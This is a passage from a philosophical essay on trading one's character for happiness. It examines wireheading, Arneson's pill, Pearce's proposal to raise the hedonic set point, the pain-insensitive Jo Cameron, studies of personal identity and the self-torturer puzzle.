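St Jules reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls preference-affecting views. On these views, it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but creating a new preference and then satisfying it has no value in itself. (Some philosophers similarly think we have reason to make existing people happier but no reason to create new happy people.) If the man refuses the pill, the preferences it would have given him never exist, so he neglects nobody's wishes. St Jules contrasts this with people who unfairly discount their own future attitudes. A thirty-year-old who spends his pension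 is ignoring preferences he will have in old age whatever he does now.

He would be hard to criticise if only present desires gave people reasons. Parfit thought this was a main weakness of subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons come from their desires. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer thinks Parfit was only partly right, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority when a person decides what to do now.

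On a preference-affecting view, a wirehead's later contentment with the electrode is no reason to have the operation. But most people already want pleasure, and the bliss would satisfy that desire. St Jules allows that the man might care more about his own well-being than about Sam, philosophy and everything else together, and sees no reason to object if that man takes the pill. Someone who cared that much about bliss could accept the electrode too. The view therefore limits which trades a person should accept, but the limit depends on that person's present attitudes.

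St Jules also considers a hybrid view that gives some weight to newly created satisfactions. On this view, it could be better for the man to leave Sam against his present wishes, but only if the gain passed some threshold. St Jules rejects this view because he thinks it still imposes too much on people whose attitudes we should simply listen to.

Heathwood defends the opposite view, that changing one's desires to fit the world is just as good for a person as changing the world to fit them. He suspects that our reaction to Faith's choice comes partly from a dislike of mind-altering pills, so he supposes instead that she would come to prefer being a pilot just by thinking about it a little longer. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that she should stop thinking and take the tests, which is odd advice for a big decision.

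We might also be biased in favour of Faith becoming an astronaut because it is a long-held ambition and looks like the greater achievement. Heathwood's next case has neither feature. A man called Riesen has to paint his house white or grey. He prefers white, but would prefer grey if he thought for longer, and he will be happy for ever with whichever he picks. Heathwood says the choice makes no difference to Riesen's interests, and this is surely right. But Riesen has no long-held attachment to lose, while the person offered the electrode has loved her children for years. A case designed to exclude such attachments can't show that replacing hers would be just as good for her.

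Heathwood's last case is harder for Dorsey. Steven is severely depressed and will spend the rest of his life in cold Fargo, North Dakota. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He doesn't now care about the weather, or even about whether he will later like the climate he lives in. He should obviously take the drug that will make him like the cold. Yet he will have that preference only if he takes the drug, so on Dorsey's principle his future enjoyment of the climate can't be a reason to choose it. A preference-affecting view can avoid this result if it counts creating a frustrated preference as bad and creating a satisfied one as neutral. Steven would then have a reason to avoid the warm-weather drug, which would leave him longing for warmth in Fargo.

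Growing up is also a problem for preference-affecting views. If a six-year-old's adult interests would be new preferences, satisfying them gives him no reason to grow up, and he would lose his love of dinosaurs by doing so. A defender could reply that he already has hidden dispositions to enjoy many adult things, and that these count now. That is plausible for music but much less plausible for his devotion to a wife he hasn't met.

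### Being glad afterwards

People often make a choice by asking how they will feel about it later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of working on a paper instead of going to a film, because tomorrow she will be glad she did. This seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old who wants a baby could similarly reason that if she has one now, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Even though she would be right about that, it would be a bad reason to have a baby at fourteen.

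Harman sets aside cases in which the later gladness is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence. A drug might warp someone's perceptions so badly that she would be delighted with disastrous choices, but nobody would think her delight was a reason to take it. The girl's gladness is different because it is reasonable to love one's child and she would fully understand her situation.

Harman suggests that the reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it in the future, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs because they think we should treat a well-informed future self as an expert.

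But the same reasoning can also support the opposite choice. If the girl waits, she will be just as glad that she waited, since she will love the child she has later. Parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant are in the same position, because they will love whoever the child becomes. The reasoning therefore supports both giving the implant and withholding it, so it must be wrong somewhere.

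The girl's gladness would come from an attachment her choice created. Harman's gladness about her paper is more like evidence that the evening was well spent, because she will care about the same things tomorrow as she does today and will be better able to judge. This suggests that later approval is a better guide the less the change has affected what the person values. A shy man who asks former patients about therapy may learn that speaking up at work was less frightening than they expected, which is useful to him whatever else therapy did to them. If they add that they now despise quiet people, he learns much less from that about whether to go.

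In one of Harman's cases, a woman wonders in peacetime whether to join the Army Reserves. She doesn't mind what other people call her laziness and wimpiness, and she likes to challenge authority. The army would make her tough, self-assured and more respectful, and she would come to value these traits. Harman argues that even here, expecting to be glad she joined is not a good reason to join.

Even if Reflection for Desires were true, it wouldn't support the electrode, because the operation destroys the patient's judgement and leaves the wirehead in a worse position to evaluate anything. The approval of the man who took the pill is harder to dismiss, since he knows exactly what he gave up and may reason as well as he ever did.

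Bliss also may not amount to approval. In *Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) argues that our attitudes make things good for us when we are disposed to take pleasure in those things. To take pleasure in something, on his account, is to have a pleasant experience that represents it. If solar flares somehow caused him pleasure, he wouldn't thereby be taking pleasure in them. The electrode's bliss seems similar. It needn't represent the operation, the wirehead's life or anything else, so it may not be an attitude towards her life. The man reading about science does take pleasure in what he reads, so by this account his reading is good for him. A hedonist would answer that the wirehead's bliss is good whether or not it is about anything. Pallies's theory leaves room for this, because it explains only how attitudes make their objects good or bad for people. But then the bliss itself would have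 to justify the operation, without support from her approval.

### Weighing every self

One compromise is to count the preferences of all a person's selves. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Tomasik, 2006) applies this to someone who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with a stranger, weighing the present self's desire against the desire of many future selves not to be ill.

The choice is more complicated when it determines which future selves will exist. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist discusses someone who will wish they were single if they marry, and wish they were married if they stay single. He argues that they should ignore how they would feel about the life they didn't lead, and compare how they would regard married life while married with how they would regard single life while single. This avoids consulting people who will never exist, but it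 seems to favour the pill, since the man would be more satisfied with his life if he took it than if he refused.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) also counts the preferences of past selves. He scores each possible outcome by taking a weighted sum of the values that the person's past, present and future selves would place on it. Suppose the man has twenty years of adult life behind him, and that all his selves from those years rate staying with Sam at 7 and life after the pill at 1. If all years have equal weight, staying scores 420 (60 × 7) and the pill scores 380 (20 × 1 + 40 × 9), so he should refuse. If past years count half as much, staying scores 350 and the pill 370, so he should accept. The pill scores higher whenever past years count less than two-thirds as much as later ones.

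Pettigrew lets the weights vary, and connectedness may affect them. This is realistic, but the man must then choose the weights that determine whether he leaves his husband. The sum also requires a common scale for selves who care about entirely different things. Without one, the two lives are incomparable. Arneson, quoted by St Jules, says it would follow that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

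Weighing every self also doesn't prevent the electrode from winning on quantity. If the wirehead's forty years score 100 each, they add 4,000 to the total. Even if her past selves rated the operation at −50 for each of their twenty years, the total would be 3,000, compared with 420 if she stays as she is. But the figure of 100 measures pleasure, whereas Pettigrew's numbers represent how much a self values its situation. A wirehead with no judgement may not value her situation at all. In that case her years add nothing to the sum, which leaves only the ratings of the past selves who were horrified by the operation.

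### Choosing what one can't imagine

L. A. Paul doubts that people can make this comparison beforehand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she argues that some experiences teach people something they could learn in no other way, and also change what they care about. Her main examples are having a child and, as a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. Even if all the vampires say they love it, someone who has never been one can't know what it is like. Paul therefore thinks that person can't rationally choose by imagining the two lives and picking the one they would rather live. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

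Pettigrew replies that we can treat this as ordinary uncertainty. A woman who doesn't know how she will value motherhood can find out how women like her have valued it, estimate the chances, and work out which choice is better on average. Paul worries that she would be leaving one of the most personal decisions of her life to statistics. That may be a loss, but people do the same when they take a doctor's advice about an operation, and they don't seem irrational. Harman's puzzle is a bigger obstacle. If vampires and parents would be glad however things turned out, a survey of how glad they are gives limited guidance about whether to join them.

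Paul's argument also gives people less reason to refuse the electrode than one might expect. Nobody can imagine endless bliss, or what it is like to have no interest in one's own children. But a mother doesn't need to know what that indifference feels like to object that her children would no longer matter to her.

### Approval before and after

If neither the earlier nor the later self can be trusted alone, one could require both to agree. A change of character made for happiness would then be acceptable only if the person endorses it beforehand and would endorse it afterwards. Endorsement requires reflection, so a wireheaded person's craving for more current doesn't count.

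| Change | Endorsed before? | Endorsed after? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy the shy man wants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arneson's pill | No | Yes | No |
| The surgeon's electrode | Usually not | No, because the wirehead can't reflect | No |
| Conversion of a firm atheist | No | Yes | No |
| Treatment a depressed patient refuses | No | Probably | No |

Requiring approval both before and after the change rules out the electrode even for an eager volunteer, because the operation would leave nobody able to approve. That seems like the right result, but the same rule would forbid a dying woman in agony to accept sedation that she will never wake from. She couldn't approve afterwards either, yet her choice seems reasonable. The rule could make an exception for people who won't be able to reflect afterwards and require only their prior approval, but this would also allow the eager volunteer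 to have the electrode.

A surgeon could also leave the wirehead able to reflect and add a second electrode that makes her approve of the first. This would be a more precise version of Harman's perception-warping drug. Patients' requests while the current is on raise a similar doubt. Excluding all approval that the change caused would go too far, because it would rule out the approval of parents, soldiers and people who have recovered from depression. It might be better to ask whether she would withdraw her approval if things turned out badly. A woman who is glad she took an antidepressant can point to her sleep and her friendships, and would presumably change her mind if the drug ruined them. The second electrode would keep the wirehead approving however badly things turned out.

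Religious conversion shows what is wrong with giving the earlier self a veto. A firm atheist may regard becoming devout as a kind of mental collapse, then convert and call it the best thing that ever happened to her. The veto would have prevented her conversion, and it would also keep a devout woman in her faith if the idea of losing it appalled her, even if she would be happier without it. Keeping both women as they are looks like the status quo bias that Bostrom and Ord describe.

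The way the change happens seems to matter more here. If the atheist converts after years of reading and argument, she never approved of the result in advance, but she did approve of reading and arguing, and she could have stopped. So perhaps people need to endorse only the process beforehand. That would allow Heathwood's pilot to think for a little longer. It might also allow a lonely man to sign up for a friendly weekend retreat and come home believing whatever the organisers wanted. To exclude this, the test would have to require that he understood how the retreat worked on people and could still question what he heard.

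The depressed patient's refusal is harder to deal with. She may turn down treatment because she believes that nothing will help, or that she doesn't deserve to feel better. Treatment would probably remove these beliefs, and she would then be grateful for it, but the test gives them the power to prevent it. Fear can have a similar effect, as when a shy man is too frightened to ring the therapist who could help him. (Whether anyone may treat these people against their will is a separate question from whether the change would be good for them.)

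The obvious solution is to ask what she would want if she weren't ill. Tomasik says that most versions of preference utilitarianism already do something like this by using idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew more, were wiser or had more experience. He warns that different ways of idealising someone may give significantly different answers. Her friends may remember what she used to want, but if the depression began in childhood, they have to imagine someone with a different character. That imagined person would be very like the woman she will be after treatment, so her preferences before treatment would no longer count independently.

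A hedonist could also use idealised preferences to argue for the electrode. Most people refuse it with something like horror, which Silverstein explains as a habit of caution that does no good when the bliss is certain. If we may set aside the depressed woman's refusal because it comes from hopelessness, the hedonist will want to set aside everyone else's because it comes from fear. A mother who turns down the electrode would say she refuses because she loves her children. To respect her refusal but set aside the depressed woman's, we would have to explain why hopelessness distorts a person's judgement and love doesn't.

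## Which parts of character should be kept?

One possible explanation is that love is worth keeping and hopelessness isn't, whatever the person who has them thinks. A limit based on this idea would depend on which parts of a character a change removes, not on how much it removes or whether the person approves. The mother could refuse the electrode because it would take something everyone should keep, and the depressed woman could let her hopelessness go.

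A limit on trading character for happiness has to specify which traits it protects. The obvious candidates are the capacity to reason and revise one's aims, responsiveness to good and bad events, attachments to particular people, and moral concern. The surgeon's electrode would destroy all of them, so protecting any one would rule it out. But protecting them might also rule out changes that people should accept.

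### Judgement, feeling, love and conscience

Reasoning has a special claim to be kept because people use it to correct their other mistakes. A woman who gives up opera to be happier can later decide that she was wrong and go back to it. If she gives up her judgement, she won't notice that anything has gone wrong. But in St Jules's version of Arneson's pill, the man who leaves Sam reasons as well as he ever did, so a limit that protected only reasoning would allow the pill. Always protecting reasoning would also be cruel. A man with dementia might be clear-headed for an hour each morning, just long enough to understand what is happening to him, and spend that hour in terror. A sedative would end both the terror and the clarity, and his family could reasonably want him to have it.

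Feelings that respond to events help keep people alive. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of the Far Out Initiative, a small group that hopes to abolish suffering, mentions children born unable to feel pain. Most of those with the purest forms of the condition die young, typically after resting a hand on a hot stove and failing to notice. It is also hard to see how a woman could care about her friends if nothing that happened to them affected how she felt. But the shy man goes to therapy partly to respond less, because a colleague's frown can spoil his week. A defender could say that he overreacts and that therapy would bring his feelings into proportion with events. That seems right, but the defender then has to say what the right proportion is.

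The best argument for protecting attachments is Cohen's, that some valuable things are irreplaceable. A mother who stopped loving her children and came to love a different family just as much would still have lost something. But a woman who adores a husband who beats her would be better off without the attachment, and hardly anyone would tell her to keep it because it is hers. The list could protect only attachments worth having, but a hedonist will say that an attachment is worth having if it brings more pleasure than pain, and that no attachment brings as much pleasure as the electrode. So the exception depends on a view about what makes love valuable that the hedonist disputes.

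Moral concern needs protection because other people suffer when someone loses it, and they never agreed to the trade. Too much of it can also do harm. A woman with a tormenting conscience may lie awake over a joke she made ten years ago, and treatment would help her by making her care less about such things. If a kind man takes a pill that makes him callous and very happy, he has done something wrong, but it isn't obvious that his life is now worse for him. So moral concern may limit what people are entitled to do for happiness without showing when a change stops being worth it to them.

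A more flexible list would protect enough of each trait rather than all of it. The shy man would still mind a serious insult after therapy, and the woman with the tormenting conscience would still keep her promises. This handles most of the examples, although the man with dementia still needs an exception. But somebody has to decide how much of each trait is enough, so the limit is again partly a matter of amount.

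### Raising the set point

The philosopher David Pearce thinks we can have lasting bliss and keep all these traits. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, he complains that people can picture lifelong happiness only as the rat at its lever or as soma, the drug that keeps citizens docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He proposes using genetic engineering to raise the hedonic set point, so that moods would still rise and fall, but around a much higher level. He calls these variations gradients of well-being, and he distinguishes being blissful from being "blissed-out". He considers drugs and electrodes crude stopgaps at best.

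Pearce blames evolution for our present set point for happiness, saying our more cheerful ancestors "got outbred or eaten or both". Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* quotes him as saying that people would suffer even in a recreated Garden of Eden. He admits that botched attempts to engineer paradise might make things worse.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the proposal with a scale on which human moods now run from −50, tortured despair, to +50, ecstasy. Pearce would move the whole range up by 100 points, so that the worst mood anyone could feel would be +50. To see how this might preserve preferences, we can treat a person's mood on a given day as the sum of two parts:

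mood = set point + response to the day's events

The figures below are invented and use the same scale.

| Change | Friend's wedding | Ordinary day | Friend's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20 | 0 | −40 |
| Higher set point, same responses | +120 | +100 | +60 |
| Higher set point, weaker responses | +102 | +100 | +96 |
| Electrode | +150 | +150 | +150 |

The second row shows Pearce's proposal, under which the wedding is still 60 points better than the death. Raising someone's set point adds the same amount to her enjoyment of any two ways of spending an evening, so whichever she enjoyed more before the change she will still enjoy more after it. Pearce says that people could go on preferring Mozart to Morrissey "while living perpetually in Seventh Heaven". The electrode removes these differences in enjoyment, so the wirehead has no reason based on pleasure to choose one thing over another.

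The cancelling works only when the options last equally long. Consider a climber who expects ten more years at an average mood of 20 if he keeps climbing, or twenty more years at 5 if he stops. If he cares only about total pleasure, climbing wins by 200 to 100. If his set point rises by 100, climbing gives him 1,200 and stopping gives him 2,100, so he should stop. He still enjoys climbing more than sitting at home by the same margin, but each year of life is now so good that the extra ten years outweigh that difference. Even a uniform rise in mood could therefore remove the activity at the centre of a hedonist's character, though a climber who values the mountains for themselves needn't change his mind.

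It is also uncertain whether anyone could raise the set point without changing the responses. *Wireheading Done Right* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2016) describes a statistical model of mood by Zita Oravecz and colleagues, in which each person has a "home base", a characteristic amount of variation around it and a characteristic speed of mood change. Because the model treats these as separate quantities, a person could in principle have a high set point and normal ups and downs. But the model only describes how moods change, so it doesn't show that a drug or a gene could alter one quantity without the others. Gómez-Emilsson also considers variation between pleasant and unpleasant moods an important part of neuroticism. If he is right, a treatment that reduced this variation would change a person's temperament as well as their mood.

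Pearce thinks that even crude drugs acting on dopamine tend to make people more curious and widen the range of things they find rewarding. Gómez-Emilsson is sympathetic to wireheading but worries about the opposite effect. People on a methamphetamine binge may spend tens of hours on the same repetitive task, because the drug reinforces whatever they are doing. He sees a similar narrowing of interests in mania and with deep brain stimulation, and it fits the woman with the thalamic electrode, who gave up almost everything except the stimulation. Both may be right, for different doses and people. Either way, these drugs change what people want as well as how good they feel, which Pearce hopes to avoid.

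### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, comes fairly close to what Pearce has in mind. She came to researchers' attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that normally causes severe pain. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*, report a lifetime of painless cuts, burns and operations. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. The researchers describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic. She also reported long-standing memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence.

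Habib and colleagues traced her condition to two genetic differences. One is a common variant of the FAAH gene, which makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is a rare deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA that they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average of four other people, and roughly three times as much of two related substances. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter lack the deletion and feel pain normally.

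What we know of her character is mostly reassuring for Pearce. According to Astral Codex Ten, she taught children with special needs and was known for her kindness and patience. She has married twice and gets on very well with her two children. The opening of Ariel Levy's New Yorker profile, which the forum user patience_limited reposted in *A world without pain*, adds that she cries easily at sad stories. News about politicians she dislikes makes her indignant, and she goes on protest marches. She has never felt the extremes of rage, dread, grief or fear. NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering* quotes her telling Levy that she could always tell when other people were upset. As far as anyone can tell, she has every trait on the list of candidates, though her responses to bad events are weaker than most people's.

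Later research supports only part of the genetic explanation. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, copied her deletion into human kidney cells, which reduced the activity of the FAAH gene by about half. They also compared her skin cells with those of four other women and found differences in a network of genes. The deletion affects the enzyme, but these experiments don't show that this effect made her cheerful.

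Findings about the common variant alone are discouraging. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism in People With Opioid and Methamphetamine Use Disorders* reports no significant link with anxiety or depression in any of the four groups it compared. *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology* describes a study of children aged 9 to 11 in which the variant didn't directly predict anxiety, though other research suggests a link may appear in adolescence. Neither study tested Cameron's combination of the variant and the deletion. Astral Codex Ten reports that a Twitter user searched a large British medical database for people with both and found a few, none of them unusually resistant to pain. This check was informal, but it is a reason for caution. Drug companies have spent two decades developing drugs that block the enzyme, but Mikaeili and colleagues note that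 none has yet reached the clinic.

Even if the genetic explanation is right, Cameron is one person, and her doctors noticed her because of an operation. Someone with the same genes who died of an unnoticed injury at thirty, or whose calm made her reckless, might never have become a case study. The philosopher Colin Klein points out in *The 'painless woman' helps us see how anxiety and fear fit in* (2019) that anxiety and fear are very difficult to separate from the experience of pain. So Cameron's calm might come directly from her brain chemistry, or from seventy years without pain. Her scores of zero show that she has no symptoms of anxiety or depression, but they don't show that she lives in bliss.

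Cameron also never had to change, because she grew up with her temperament. She chose her work and friends to suit it, and learned to watch for injuries she couldn't feel. An anxious woman who acquired the same mutations at fifty might lose habits that her marriage and career depended on. Cameron's life is evidence that a kind, attached and thoughtful person can suffer very little, but we can't tell from it how much of an existing character would survive such a change.

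### Content at a friend's death

The most troubling story about Cameron concerns her first husband, who had bipolar disorder and killed himself. Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying that she considered the state he had been in and thought, "Maybe it's good." She went back to work the day after the funeral. She admits this sounds cold but denies that it was. In her view, horrible things happen, and when you can no longer help one person, you have to help everyone else.

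The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, worried about this kind of response in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). It thought that painful feelings are often the right response to painful events, and that mood-brightening drugs could disconnect people's feelings from their lives. A woman who felt fine when her closest friend died would seem not to have grasped what had happened, or to have cared less than everyone supposed. On this view, grief fits a loss much as a true belief fits the facts. It matches the size of the loss partly by being painful.

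Pearce could answer that his proposal preserves grief, because the friend's death still lowers her mood by 40 points, and a day at +60 would be terrible for someone used to +100. But +60 is higher than any mood human beings can now reach, and it is hard to believe that someone who feels that good at a friend's funeral is grieving in the ordinary sense. Her experience might be more like the end of a wonderful holiday, when the traveller is still happy but less happy than yesterday. In some of his posts on HedWeb, Pearce suggests replacing pain with "smart neuroprostheses" as well as with gradients of bliss. A device that warned of a hot stove without hurting would clearly be better than pain, but one that only registered a friend's death would leave out what the Council cared about.

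A better reply is that the Council's argument combines two demands, that a friend's death should make a great difference to the survivor and that the difference should hurt. A woman can meet the first demand by sitting with her friend in hospital, thinking about her for years and keeping the promises she made. Cameron cries easily at sad stories, which suggests that someone can be moved without being crushed. Many dying people hope their friends will miss them, but very few want them to be miserable.

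Ordinary grief also falls short of the standard. In *Love and Death* (2007), the philosopher Dan Moller discusses evidence that many widowed people recover surprisingly fast. He finds this disquieting because it suggests that we matter less to those who love us than we had assumed. But he doesn't think we should simply wish to suffer longer. The spouse is still dead a year later, so if grief had to match the loss exactly, it could never properly end. Few people accept that. Most think it is fitting to grieve and then for the grief to fade, but they disagree about how soon.

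A woman who felt content when her friend died might care as much as before, but not in the same way. A hedonist would say the difference did her no harm.

The electrode would leave her exactly as happy at the funeral as on any other day. Most people object to that much more strongly than to a gentler grief. The third row of the table falls between the two, because a death lowers her mood by four points and so hardly affects her. Treatment for depression, by contrast, can make grief possible again. A severely depressed woman may feel nothing at a friend's funeral and weep only once she begins to recover.

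### Beyond the human range

Another way to limit the kind of change is to keep people within the range of human experience. The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends a limit like this in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). What he calls moderate enhancement improves a person's significant abilities to levels within or close to what human beings can now achieve. Radical enhancement takes them far beyond those levels. Agar accepts much moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, because he thinks we value our experiences and achievements partly from a human point of view. Radically enhanced people might lose touch with what made their earlier lives worth living. He also doubts that their satisfaction afterwards would prove anything. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, for example, the people whom the aliens transform are perfectly content with the result.

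Agar is mostly concerned with intelligence and lifespan, but his distinction gives plausible answers about mood. The depressed woman's recovery is moderate, and so is becoming as calm as Cameron, since at least one human being is already that calm. Pearce's 100-point rise is radical. Pearce more or less agrees. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says that people could keep as much or as little of their current preferences as they like, but he also predicts that superhappy life will probably be "alien beyond human comprehension". His assurance about Mozart therefore applies better to the early stages of his project than to the later ones.

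Agar's line between moderate and radical enhancement limits what a person may gain, but the objection to the electrode is mostly about what she would lose. A weaker electrode might produce only the pleasure of a very good human day, every day, and still end her love for her children. Her mood would stay within the human range, so Agar could object to the loss only on grounds other than this distinction.

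Bostrom takes the opposite view in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He calls someone posthuman if at least one of their general capacities (healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion) greatly exceeds anything people can now attain without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be extremely good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for existing people. He compares becoming posthuman to growing up, much as he and Ord did.

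The comparison is less reassuring for someone who already has forty years of attachments. But Bostrom's definition of emotional capacity is helpful, because it includes both the ability to enjoy life and the ability to respond with appropriate feelings to events and other people. A wirehead's unvarying bliss would improve the first and destroy the second, so Bostrom can welcome enormous changes in character and still reject the electrode. He disagrees with Agar about whether our present concerns should limit what we become. Agar thinks they largely should, while Bostrom thinks there may be great goods that we can't yet appreciate but would have good reason to want.

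In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would be left for people to do if technology had solved every practical problem and they could adjust their own minds at will. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people are too quick to dismiss, and adds four other things:

- Experience with texture, so that the pleasure comes with an appreciation of things like beauty and truth.
- Activities that people do for their own sake.
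- Artificial purposes, such as the goals that players adopt in a game.
- Ties to a culture and to other people, which can give someone purposes that don't depend on their own whims.

The electrode provides only the pleasure on Bostrom's list. The list describes what a blissful life should contain, but gives little guidance on what a particular person should keep. The man who takes the pill and spends his life reading happily about science would have pleasure, texture and an activity he does for its own sake. If he also joined a science club and set himself the goal of reading every book on beetles, he would have nearly everything Bostrom asks for, but Sam would still be alone. Anyone who thinks the man has lost something must care about his attachment to Sam in particular, as Cohen would, and not only about whether his life contains attachments.

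### What people try to protect

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin ran four studies asking healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve various social, emotional and cognitive abilities. The participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than traits like memory. How morally acceptable they found an improvement predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take the drug themselves.

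If these answers set the limit, the shy man would have to stay shy, because social comfort is what he wants to improve. The answers also depended on the advertising. The reluctance to change fundamental traits disappeared when a slogan presented the same drug as enabling people to be who they really were, rather than more than that. The participants were also deciding whether to improve a trait, not whether to lose it. Someone might refuse a pill that would make her kinder because she thinks she is kind enough, and be horrified by a pill that would make her cruel.

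*Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviews other experiments on which changes make someone a different person. In one early study, people read about doctors moving the brain of a man called Jim into a new body. They agreed that the patient was still Jim only if his memories survived the operation. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) then gave participants a list of traits and asked how much a change in each would affect whether someone was still the same person. Changes in moral traits had a larger effect than any others, including changes in memory.

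Strohminger and Nichols found a similar pattern in 2015 among relatives of patients with degenerative diseases. Frontotemporal dementia can damage moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis damages movement. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to see the patient as a different person, and moral changes were linked to the worst damage to relationships. This evidence from real patients is more believable than answers about brain transplants, though the three diseases differ in many other ways.

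Earp, Joshua Skorburg and colleagues (2019) found a related result with addiction, perhaps the nearest thing to wireheading that most people have seen. Americans who read about someone becoming addicted to drugs rated the addict closer to "a completely different person" than to completely the same one. Further experiments suggested that readers gave these ratings because they thought the addict had become morally worse. The electrode may horrify people for a similar reason, if they picture the wirehead as someone who lets her children go hungry. An experimenter could test this by describing two equally blissful wireheads, one who neglects everybody and one who remains kind.

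In *Gauging Personal Identity*, the philosopher Kevin Tobia describes experiments, published in 2015, that complicate all these findings. They use the story of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived an iron spike through the head. Some participants read that Phineas was extremely kind before the accident and extremely cruel afterwards, while others read the reverse. The experiments tested judgments of numerical identity by asking whether one man had changed or Phineas had died and someone else now existed. Participants who read about the improvement were more inclined to think he was still Phineas, although the two changes were equally large.

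Tobia found the same effect with one of Parfit's examples. A young Russian socialist plans to give his inherited estates to the peasants, and signs a document that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to treat him as no longer existing if he ever loses his ideals. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Tobia compared this with a version in which the young man wants to keep the land and later wants to give it away. Participants agreed more strongly in the second version that the older man was the same person and could release his wife from her promise.

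Tobia's results make it difficult to use such findings to justify protecting moral traits above all others. If whether a change is for better or worse is irrelevant to identity, then people's judgements about identity respond to something irrelevant, and we should trust them less. If it is relevant, we have to know which changes are improvements before we can say whether someone has become a different person. Then "she would be a different person" can't explain why the electrode is a change for the worse, because people may say it only when they already think the change is for the worse.

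There are other reasons the surveys don't establish a limit. Earp and colleagues note that most participants in this research have come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, so people elsewhere may protect different traits. Even if everyone agreed, they could all be wrong, as they could be about the experience machine. A change can also make someone seem like a different person without being a change for the worse. For example, the cruel man's wife might say that he had become a new man, and be very glad of it.

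The study of patients' relatives is more useful for deciding what to protect because, besides recording opinions about identity, it found that families had worse relationships with patients who had changed morally. Strohminger and Nichols concluded that treatments should try to preserve moral function for the sake of patients' and families' well-being. That is a good reason for a woman to protect her moral concern if she values her family or would be miserable without them. A wirehead wouldn't be miserable without them, so she has this reason only if she values her family.

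## If each small step is worth taking, where does one stop?

A woman who values her family has a reason to refuse the electrode if the surgeon offers it as a single operation. But suppose he offers to reach the same result in small stages, each of which makes her a little happier and takes away so little of her character that refusing would seem fussy. She could set a limit on how much she changes or on which traits she keeps, but any limit will fall between two stages that hardly differ, and the surgeon can fairly ask why she accepted one and refuses the next.

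### From heaps to dials

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces arguments of this shape to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. "Sorites" comes from the Greek word for a heap. In Mahtani's (2018) version in *Vagueness*, a million grains make a heap. The word "heap" has no sharp boundary, so taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if that is true every time, a single grain is a heap.

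The surgeon can similarly argue that a tiny change of character is a good trade for happiness, and that one more tiny change can't turn a good trade into a bad one, so the electrode is a good trade too. Nobody believes the conclusion about the grain, and the woman might dismiss the surgeon's argument as the same trick. But each of the surgeon's steps makes her happier, while removing a grain benefits nobody.

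*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. He can leave the dial alone or advance it by one, and each advance earns him $10,000. In White's (2017) account, the man prefers every setting to the one before, because it feels no worse and he is richer. Yet at 1,000 he will be in so much pain that he would give back the whole $10 million to have the device turned off. His preferences are intransitive, which means they don't rank the settings in a single order from worst to best.

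Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he mentions eating one more bite, smoking, and "pleasurable moments of idleness and wasted lives". The steps can also be large enough to notice. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), point out that it seems just as reasonable to accept a slight but noticeable increase in pain for a large sum, while still preferring poverty to lasting agony.

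A pleasant version of the dial replaces the money with happiness and the pain with a loss of character. Each step up makes a mother noticeably happier and weakens her love for her children too slightly for her or them to detect. At setting 1,000 she has the full electrode. She prefers every setting to the one before, but if she had to choose today between 0 and 1,000, she would choose 0.

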